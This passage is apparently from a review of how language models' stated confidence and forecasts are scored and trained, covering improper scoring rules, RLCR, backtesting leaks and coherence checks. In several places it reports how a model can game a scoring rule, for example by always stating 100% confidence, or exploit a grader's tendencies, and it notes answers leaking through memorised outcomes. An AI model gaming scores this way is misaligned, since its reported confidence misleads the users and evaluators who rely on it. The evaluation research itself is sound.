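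*VB* (2026), a benchmark about what is visible in an image, uses an improper scoring rule. A right answer scores its stated confidence, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores 0.25. Errors score 0 to stop models from getting credit for wrong answers with low confidence. But an answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence q scores pq on average, so a model does best by always stating 100%. The scoring of the "whelp" vocabulary question had the same flaw. A model that exploits the rule abstains only when p is below 25%. A model that states its confidence honestly averages p² by answering, so it should abstain whenever p is below 50%, and it scores lower on average.

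### Rewarding agreement between samples

Stated confidence can also be unstable. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with RLCR and sampled several replies to the same question. Replies that gave the same answer often stated quite different confidences, so the percentage a user sees depends partly on which reply the model happened to generate. Damani and colleagues had reported that RLCR reduces this variation. Both findings can be true if a good deal of variation remains.

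Yu and colleagues therefore train the model so that agreement among its replies becomes a better guide to correctness, rather than asking it for a percentage. During training, the model writes eight replies to each question. A right reply earns a bonus equal to the share of the other replies that agree with it, and a wrong reply earns a bonus equal to the share that disagree with it. If this works, the model will repeat its right answers and vary its wrong ones, which would reduce the repeated errors that make answer frequencies misleading.

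The bonus can't be the only reward, because wrong replies can earn more of it than right ones. Suppose that five of eight replies give the right answer, "tungsten", and three say "tantalum". Each "tungsten" agrees with four of the seven others and earns 0.57, while each "tantalum" disagrees with five of the seven others and earns 0.71. When nearly all the replies are wrong, the bonus mainly rewards variety. Yu and colleagues prove that the bonus affects how much the replies agree but doesn't directly reward switching to the right answer, so they add the ordinary point for correctness, which does.

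They also raise the weight of the bonus during training until it exceeds that of the correctness point. This brings back a version of the answer-choice problem on hard questions. With a weight of 1.5, a reply that no other reply shares earns 1 point if it is right and 1.5 if it is wrong. They justify the schedule by saying that right replies have become common by then, but the three trained models were right on only 24% to 30% of the HotpotQA questions.

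The measured results are still good. Yu and colleagues compute a confidence by grouping the replies by meaning, calculating the semantic entropy, and raising e to the power of minus that entropy. The other three question sets contain trivia and web searches.

| Model | Calibration error on HotpotQA, before → after | Average calibration error on three other sets, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
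| Llama | 0.29 → 0.10 | 0.13 → 0.11 |
| Qwen | 0.31 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.11 |
| Mistral | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.18 → 0.14 |

All three models improved greatly on the kind of question they trained on, but only Qwen improved comparably on other questions. The confidence numbers also come from a formula that isn't a natural estimate of a success rate. For answers with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives a confidence of 0.41, so the model would look underconfident even if those shares matched the chances of being right. Because the models repeated their errors too often to begin with, a formula that gives low numbers would tend to score better.

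### What a model learns from confidence training

Besides using rewards, researchers can train a model's confidence by having it imitate example answers with suitable percentages. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered a test of this method on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that gave nearly maximal confidence to 98% of its answers on trivia questions.

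Cacioli drew ten replies from a model to each of 2,000 trivia questions and counted how many were right. The count set the confidence stated in the training example, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were. The plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it errors. After training, accuracy on new questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the model's stated confidence went from slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones to no better than chance.

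The filter caused the failure by removing the questions whose common answer was wrong. All ten replies were right on 963 of the questions and all ten were wrong on 729, leaving only 308 in between. After filtering, nearly every remaining example had a stated confidence of 95%, so the model learned to write 95%.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, an exploratory step outside the preregistered plan. The model now gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 77% of the time, counting ties as half. A control model trained on the same percentages, shuffled among the questions, stayed at 50%. But the successful model used only two percentages. It wrote 5% after 494 answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% after 498 answers, of which 77% were right. Its Brier score works out to about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a constant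 forecast at its overall accuracy. Replacing the two percentages with 22% and 77% would improve the score to about 0.175. Accuracy fell by about the same amount as in the failed version, so including wrong answers in the training examples probably didn't cause the drop.

Cacioli compares this 77% with 99.9% for the ten replies and describes the difference as information lost when ten replies are compressed into one percentage. That comparison overstates the value of sampling, because the 99.9% comes from counting how many replies were right, which requires the answer key. A user without the key can only count how many replies agree, which can't reveal an error repeated in all ten.

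Trained confidence may have the same blind spot. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) tested ten small open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained a copy of each model, using a squared-error penalty, to predict the probability that the original would give to the correct option before any answer appeared. The copy couldn't affect the original's answers, so it couldn't make its task easier by choosing a worse one.

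The researchers trained the models on some topics and tested them on others to see how well the predictions carried over. Before training, the models' written confidence estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the new topics was 0.73.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, the concentration of the original model's answers. Concentration is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives all the probability to one option, whether or not that option is right. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others has a concentration of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

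| Qwen3.5-9B, new topics within the same subject | Correlation of trained confidence with accuracy | Correlation with concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

In medicine, the trained confidence tracked how firmly the model had settled on an answer (its concentration) more closely than whether that answer was right. Confidence was high for many questions that the model reliably got wrong, and it never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although the model's actual accuracy was often much lower. Most of the other models showed the same pattern in medicine and science. In arithmetic, where the test topics were closely related to the training topics, confidence tracked accuracy. In general, confidence tracked accuracy only on questions similar to the training data, and tracked concentration on more distant ones. The models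 learned to track concentration early in training and accuracy later.

On unfamiliar questions, then, training can teach a model to report in one reply roughly what a researcher would learn by sampling many times. That saves computation but doesn't catch errors that the model makes every time. This limitation would also explain the calibration errors of around 0.2 when researchers tested RLCR outside its training domain. However, the models in this experiment made their predictions before answering and without reasoning, whereas an RLCR model writes an analysis of its answer before stating its confidence, and that analysis might expose a mistake. Researchers could test whether an RLCR model states lower confidence on unfamiliar questions that it gets wrong in every sample than on questions that it always gets right.

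## Free-form questions about future events

A question about a future event is the standard case of a forecast. If someone asks in June who will be a country's prime minister in August, no answer key exists yet. Learning more facts helps only up to a point, because some of what decides an election hasn't happened yet. The LifeEval and census questions also left uncertainty that no amount of knowledge could remove, but researchers could estimate it from life tables or a large survey, which they can't do for a single election.

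One election is also weak evidence about the forecast. A win for the candidate is only 1.4 times as likely under a forecast of 70% as under one of 50%. Telling a true rate of 70% from one of 60% takes about a hundred independent events.

Future events often aren't independent. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a system that forecasts American politics in 2025 from the standpoint of September 2024, when many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. Suppose all the answers depend on it and each party has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster states 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A forecaster who bets on one party, stating 90% or 10% accordingly, scores 0.01 if that party wins and 0.81 if it loses, which averages 0.41. But half the time, that forecaster tops the ranking with what looks like a long run of successes.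 If many models with different leanings take the test, the winner is probably one whose leaning happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that no single event affects them all.

### Questions made from the news

Many earlier tests took their questions from prediction markets, where people bet mostly on yes-or-no outcomes. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, wanted questions that a model has to answer in its own words. One example asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives a name and the probability that the name is right. (The answer was Yulia Svyrydenko.)

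The researchers started with about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. One language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote three questions for each article, each with background, a deadline, a source for settling the question and a short answer taken from the article. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, removed the 60% of questions that failed its checks, mostly because the article didn't clearly settle them. It then kept the best question from each article and rewrote any that gave away the answer. Over 40% of the selected questions had contained the answer word for word, even though the instructions forbade it. The researchers also removed questions with numerical answers, leaving 52,183 of the original 745,000 questions.

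As a check, another model was given the source articles, and it answered 95% of the questions correctly. A model trained on the unfiltered questions became a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

A language model graded the replies by checking whether the predicted answer meant the same as the real one, so "Geoffrey Hinton" would match "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". Chandak and colleagues used different graders for training and testing, in case the trained model had learned to exploit the training grader's tendencies. The two graders agreed on about 97% of replies.

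The final test had 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from newspapers that hadn't supplied any training questions. The models received five passages from news articles published at least a month before the event was settled. Such passages raised accuracy by 9% to 18%, depending on the model.

### The score for a named outcome

Chandak and colleagues call their measure a Brier score, but higher scores are better and it includes credit for being right. It has the same formula as the RLCR reward, so its average equals the accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score. They derived it from the version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. Since the model names only one answer, they treated all the others as having a probability of zero. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly correct, because a forecaster who gives one candidate a 40%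 chance usually has some idea how to divide the other 60% among the rest.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on 20,000 free-form questions and tested on questions from July 2025. The last two columns of the table below are derived from the published figures.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Published score (higher is better) | Ordinary Brier score (lower is better) | Brier score of a constant forecast |
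| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 19.3% | −0.009 | 0.202 | 0.156 |
| After training | 22.4% | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.174 |

Before training, the model would have scored better if it had assigned a probability of 19.3% to every answer. After training, its own probabilities scored better than a constant one would have. About a third of the gain in the published score came from more correct answers and two thirds from better probabilities.

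When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only right answers, the model became so overconfident that its score fell below zero, the score it would have received by stating 0% confidence every time. When they used the RLCR formula, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its replies. Many of the best guesses about future events are unlikely to be right, and under that formula a guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, receives an average reward of only 0.0025, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". The researchers therefore added a further point for each right answer. This raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.0525, and the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. The share of "Unknown" replies fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose without any loss in the score.

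The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, was trained on the full set of free-form questions plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On the 302 test questions, it had a better score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size. It was also more accurate than the even larger Qwen3-235B, though less accurate than some other large models. With so few questions, the standard error of an accuracy figure can be almost three percentage points, so small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

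Calibration also improved on SimpleQA and two other sets of questions, none of them about the future. Part of the improvement may again come from generally lower confidence, which helps on a set as hard as SimpleQA.

### When the outcome leaks in

Chandak and colleagues tested the model on events that had already happened but whose outcomes were supposed to be hidden from it. Forecasters call this backtesting, and researchers rely on it because waiting for real outcomes can take months or years. It works only if no information about the outcome reaches the model, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways such information can reach it.

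The model's training data may include the outcome. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date as a guide for users, but the data can contain some later material. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that it was trained on later material, since newspapers were already discussing a possible November meeting in October.

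Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020. The top results were about American politics, though the date had little association with politics until the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. One page had the wrong date, and another was an old article on the Electoral College that a present-day search engine ranked highly.

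Sometimes the fact that a question has been settled reveals its answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that gets this question in a 2025 backtest can rule out "yes", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a set compiled by Halawi and colleagues had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in a set by Tao and colleagues.

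Questions written from news articles can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in a set by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Even weak classifiers were right on more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set. Free-form questions are harder to exploit in this way, but they can still give away part of what happened. Asking who Ukraine's new prime minister will be reveals that there will be a new one, so the model's probability is conditional on a change of government.

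Testing a model on events whose outcomes it already knows is like testing it on a memorised answer key, but it undermines the test more. A test of factual knowledge is supposed to reward remembering lasting facts, such as which element has atomic number 74. The concern there is that the model may have memorised the test questions and know much less about similar ones. In forecasting, remembering who won the last election shows nothing about a model's ability to predict the next. Keeping the questions private also helps less. It could protect the answers to ConfidenceBench, but an election result is in thousands of articles regardless of who has seen the question.

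The effect can be large. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 without a search tool on 120 questions about past events, and it got 69.2% right. Of these questions, 65 had opened before the model's cutoff in August 2025. GPT-5.4 got 52.7% of the other 55 right, which implies about 83% on the earlier 65. Memory may not account for the whole gap, since the later questions could also have been harder.

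### Beating a constant forecast

Even without leaks, a Brier score needs to be compared with that of a constant forecast. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, made this comparison with 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They gave six models only the text of each question and asked for a probability. About half the questions concerned events settled on or after 30 June 2025, and the table shows the results for those. The constant forecast, the share of these questions that turned out "yes", had a Brier score of 0.216.

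| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Brier score | Improvement on the constant forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.234 | −0.018 |

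The Claude models beat the constant forecast by a modest but statistically significant margin. The larger Qwen model did about as well as the constant forecast, and the smaller one did worse. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the constant forecast uses the exact share of "yes" outcomes, which nobody making a real forecast would know in advance.

Li and colleagues describe these questions as coming after the models' cutoffs, but according to their own table of dates, this is untrue for three of the four Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 could have seen the outcomes of at least 480 of the 1,152 questions it answered in usable form. This doesn't seem to have helped it, since it did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the same questions. Opus 4.1, whose stated cutoff comes before all of these outcomes, had the best score, so leakage can't explain why the Claude models beat the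 constant forecast.

Opus's score of 0.193 is its calibration error (the average squared gap) of 0.012, minus its separation of 0.034, plus 0.215 for the overall mix of outcomes. Perfect calibration would have improved the score by only 0.012. Any larger improvement would have to come from better separating the events that happened from those that didn't, and without news to read, the model may not have been able to do that much better.

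A constant forecast is also needed to compare scores on different kinds of questions. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, but that doesn't prove it is better at forecasting geopolitics. If nearly all the geopolitical questions turned out "no", they were easy to score well on. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions scores 0 on the rare events and 0.25 on the rest, which averages 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the rest averages about 0.10. The second forecaster therefore ranks higher by Brier score, even if the rare events were the ones that mattered.

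Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with Polymarket's prices, so their results don't show how much better an informed forecaster would have done. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus outscored a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

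### Numbers, dates and unchosen options

WorldReasoner, the benchmark by Chi and colleagues, has 345 questions, each with a simulated date. A model can search only articles published before that date. Of the questions, 238 are yes-or-no, 46 are multiple choice, 40 ask for a quantity and 21 ask when something will happen. The Brier score covers only the first two types, so it leaves out 61 questions (18%).

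Those 61 questions still count toward accuracy. A quantity is right if it falls within 10% of the true value, and a date has to match exactly. A model may also give a range, which is right if it contains the true value. Chi and colleagues mention no penalty for width, so an extremely wide range would presumably be marked right. Counting these questions also means that accuracy and the Brier score cover different sets of questions. When GPT-5.4 had to draw a diagram of causes and effects as well as search for articles, its accuracy was nine points lower than with search alone, but its Brier score was almost identical (0.182 and 0.181).

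For multiple-choice questions, WorldReasoner's score uses only the model's confidence in the option it chose. Suppose two models both choose option A with 50% confidence, and B turns out to be right. The first gave B 45% and C 5%, while the second gave B 5% and C 45%. WorldReasoner gives both a score of 0.25. Adding up the squared differences between probability and outcome for all three options gives the first model 0.555 and the second 1.355, where lower is better. The free-form questions of Chandak and colleagues also omit the probabilities of other answers, since the model states only its best guess.

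A forecast of a number can be scored properly by turning it into many yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose that a model forecasts next year's inflation and gives 20% to a rate of 2%, 50% to 3% and 30% to 4%. For any threshold x, this implies a probability F(x) that inflation will be x or lower. Once the figure is out, each of these probabilities has a Brier score, and adding them up over all thresholds gives the continuous ranked probability score:

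score = ∫ (F(x) − y(x))² dx

where y(x) is 1 if the actual number is x or lower, and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Here F is 0.2 between 2% and 3% and 0.7 between 3% and 4%. If inflation is 3%, the score is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13.

| Actual inflation | Score of the spread-out forecast | Score of a forecast with 100% on 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3% | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.53 | 1 |

The rule is proper because forecasters get the best expected score at every threshold by reporting the probability they believe. Unlike the log score of the probability on the exact answer, it also gives credit for near misses. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, the score is the distance between that number and the true value.

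The score is in the units of the question, percentage points in this case. Before averaging it with a score in dollars, a researcher has to rescale both, for example by dividing each by the typical size of past changes. Dates work the same way, with thresholds such as "by the end of March". Any probability left over after the last threshold is the probability that the event happens later or never.

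If a model can only give a range, its answer can still be scored with a proper scoring rule. For a range meant to contain the true value 80% of the time, with a 10% chance of missing on each side, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. An extremely wide range therefore scores badly even if it contains the true value.

### The choice of scoring rule in training

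Proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize a slightly wrong probability, and the difference can be large for unlikely events. Stating 54% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, and so does stating 1% when the true chance is 5%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the second error is about 13 times the penalty for the first.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five versions of GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. They rewarded each version with a different proper scoring rule.

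Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), and two rules from the beta family. The Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally, while Beta(2,8) puts most of the weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) puts most of it near 50%. Of the test's 965 other questions, 28.5% turned out "yes", and the bottom row is calculated from that share.

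| Rule used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Constant forecast of 28.5% | 0.204 | −0.598 | 0 |

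Every rule improved the model. Beta(8,8) helped least, which makes sense because most of these events were unlikely and that rule gives little weight to low probabilities. The other four gave similar results.

Turtel and colleagues also estimated the bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and information (variation that tracks the outcome) in the trained models' forecasts. Training with the Brier score added the most information, and training with the log score reduced noise the most. The log-trained model may therefore suit someone who acts on single forecasts. Averaging many forecasts cancels much of the noise, so someone who can do that may prefer the Brier-trained model.

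The main comparison used one training run per rule, and random differences between runs are about as large as the gaps among the best four rules. When the researchers trained three models with each of the two leading rules, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The difference in the types of error appeared again in these runs. Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the questions. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison on another model or set of questions.

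Sampling five forecasts for each question and taking their median, rather than voting on an answer, also improved accuracy. The untrained model's Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the gain from training with the Brier score. The Brier-trained model's score improved from 0.165 to 0.161.

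## Consistency between related questions

A forecast about 2028 can't get a Brier score until 2028. Until then, a researcher can only compare the model's replies with one another, checking them for stability and coherence. A model is stable if it gives the same answer when someone rewords the question or asks it again on another day. It is coherent if the probabilities it gives to related claims obey the laws of probability. A model that always gives a 60% chance to inflation rising next year and a 55% chance to inflation not rising is stable but incoherent, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

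### Rewording a question and asking it again

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated replies to 22 questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and across wordings, and it found clear failures in a handful of cases. Chatbots also sometimes presented outdated information as current, when they should have changed their answers. If the rules on asylum support change in week five, a chatbot that gives the same answer for all ten weeks is wrong for about half of them. Full Fact could tell correct updates from errors because it had written benchmark answers. Without those, two conflicting replies show only that one of them is wrong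 or that the facts have changed.

A forecast also includes a probability, which can change even when the answer doesn't. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of measuring a model's confidence, including stated confidence, token probabilities and small networks trained on the model's internal activity. They used 11 models and four sets of factual questions. To test stability, they varied the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the confidence levels for the same answer.

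Nearly every method passed this test. On the PopQA questions, stated confidence typically varied by only about two percentage points between wordings. But its calibration error on those questions was 0.61, and its Brier score was 0.59, far worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time. The test was also mild, since the researchers reworded only the instructions and not the question.

Xia and colleagues then sampled ten answers to each question to test whether confidence changes with the answer's meaning. They took the average gap in confidence between the most common answer and the rarest one, and subtracted the average gap among repetitions of the most common answer. For stated confidence on PopQA, the result was 0.07. A model that writes "tungsten, 80%" in one reply may therefore give "tantalum" a confidence close to 80% in another.

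An estimator can score well on ordinary calibration even if it gives right and wrong answers to the same question identical confidence. Xia and colleagues simulated one that used each question's difficulty but ignored the answer, and it had a calibration error of only 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.17. Requiring coherence rules this out in many cases, because two incompatible answers can't both have a probability above 50%.

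### A sure loss and a better score

Suppose a shopkeeper treats the model's two inflation probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if the claim on them comes true. The shopkeeper will pay 60 cents for "inflation will rise" and 55 cents for "inflation won't rise". A bettor sells the shopkeeper both tickets for $1.15. Exactly one pays out, so the shopkeeper gets back $1 and loses 15 cents whatever inflation does. If the two probabilities added up to less than one, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

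Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on de Finetti's theorem that a finite set of probabilities is open to a guaranteed loss exactly when no probability distribution could have produced them.

Betting isn't essential to the argument, because the same fault shows up in the Brier score. Suppose someone takes half of the excess 0.15 off each figure, which gives 0.525 and 0.475:

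| Forecasts for "rise" and "no rise" | Total Brier score if inflation rises | Total Brier score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.4² + 0.55² = 0.4625 | 0.6² + 0.45² = 0.5625 |
| 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.475² + 0.475² = 0.45125 | 0.525² + 0.525² = 0.55125 |

The new pair is better by 0.01125 in both cases. The original two forecasts form the point (0.60, 0.55). The possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The new pair, (0.525, 0.475), is the nearest point on that line, so by Pythagoras's theorem, moving there cuts the squared distance to either outcome by the same amount. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a 2009 proof by Joel Predd and colleagues that extends this to other proper scoring rules, showing that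 for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens.

This guarantee applies to the total score, not to the score of each forecast. If inflation does rise, the original 0.60 for "inflation will rise" scores 0.16 and its replacement scores a worse 0.226, so the whole gain comes from the other forecast. Coherence also doesn't show which probabilities are right, since 0.05 and 0.95 add up to one too.

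### Ten checks on forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned this idea into an automatic test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 written from news articles. The questions had already resolved, but only after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could immediately compare coherence with Brier scores.

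GPT-4o wrote the related questions. It negated or paraphrased single questions and combined pairs into new ones, such as whether both events will happen, or whether one will happen if the other does. Random pairs lead to questions that nobody would ask, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka grows more rice, so a language model rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another model call rejected sets with faulty logic, because a perfectly coherent forecaster can fail the check if, for instance, the supposed negation has a different deadline from the original. The forecaster received each question separately.

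To measure a violation, Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader betting against a market maker who quotes the model's probabilities. They chose a type of market maker for which the trader's guaranteed profit equals the guaranteed improvement in the total log score. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, this is

violation = −2 × ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The inflation pair has a violation of 0.023, so it fails the check, which counts any violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1, have a violation of about 0.01. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also off by 0.1, but their violation is 0.057.

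The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each check, where P(A) is the model's probability for A. The last column compares forecasters built on eight models, with and without chain of thought. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Check | What should hold | o1-mini's failures, site / news questions | Correlation with Brier score, site / news questions |
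| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% / 48% | 0.14 / −0.24 |
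| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% / 63% | 0.20 / 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| Two conditionals | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% / 54% | 0.78 / 0.75 |

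Combining all ten checks gives correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the Brier scores. The error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, has correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same scores, so the combined measure predicts which forecasters do well only slightly better than an ordinary exam does. The conditional check looks much better, with a correlation of 0.92. That figure is probably too high because it is the best of ten results, but the check also did well on the news questions. All these correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues excluded any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. The correlations are also based on each forecaster's overall results, so they can't be used to identify which of a model's forecasts are wrong.

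### What an ignorant forecaster can pass

A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, even though its answers contain no information about the events. Paleka and colleagues point out that it also passes the paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It passes all of the first seven checks in the table but fails the last three. For example, a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B given A imply a 25% chance of both, but the model answers 50%. On the news questions, those three checks have the highest correlations with the Brier score. That makes sense, since a check that an uninformed forecaster passes can't do much to separate uninformed forecasters from informed ones.

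Passing all ten checks wouldn't prove knowledge either. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are absurd, but they are coherent on any set of questions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) warns that larger models may look more coherent partly because they become "more confidently degenerate". Its measure of incoherence can't distinguish this from real improvement.

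Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a model's forecasts by repairing the incoherence that lowers its score. Their forecaster asks GPT-4o mini a question and some related ones, finds the best coherent replacement for the answers, and returns the new probability for the original question. It became more consistent on the checks used in the repair, but its Brier score and its results on other checks didn't reliably improve. This agrees with the inflation example, where repair was guaranteed to improve the total score over both questions but could worsen the forecast for the original question.

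*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* applies a similar repair to a base model's probabilities for 412 factual claims. Reconciling each claim's probability with that of its negation raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%. Forcing two paraphrases to agree lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.8%, though with so few claims this drop may be due to chance.

Training a model to be consistent has the same weakness, because a model can learn to pass the checks without learning anything about the world. Consistency may still be a useful early sign of forecasting ability in models not trained this way. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which researchers will be able to use to test whether the correlation holds over several years.

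### Testing the laws of probability in 2026

Language models can make mistakes when writing negations, so Andrews and Sarkar chose questions whose logic is exact. They gave 15 models a stock's returns for the past 60 days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation either side. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and they asked about each one in a separate session.

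Their measure is the profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of tickets traded. For the inflation pair, it is 7.5 cents. In one set of replies, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between minus one standard deviation and zero, 0.3833 to one between zero and plus one, and 0.8167 to the combined range. The two parts add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole makes 1.1 cents whatever the return.

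GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average incoherence of 0.2 cents, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, with about 20 cents. The 15 Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, presumably because nobody can predict the next day's return much more precisely than its usual range. More coherent models tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, since by the Pythagoras argument an average incoherence of 20 cents adds at least 0.003 to the average Brier score over the 14 events, whatever the market does.

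Coherence also depended heavily on the prompt. For GPT-OSS-120B, listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the probabilities more coherent. Telling it to count those returns itself and start from the resulting proportions made the probabilities much less coherent, as did adding a news headline. Irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. A coherence score, like a calibration figure, therefore describes a model and prompt together.

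Li and colleagues show that consistency also depends on how the researcher gets the probability from the model. They compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of their 160 items has exactly one correct label out of three. In most items, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applies and, separately, whether it does not apply, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

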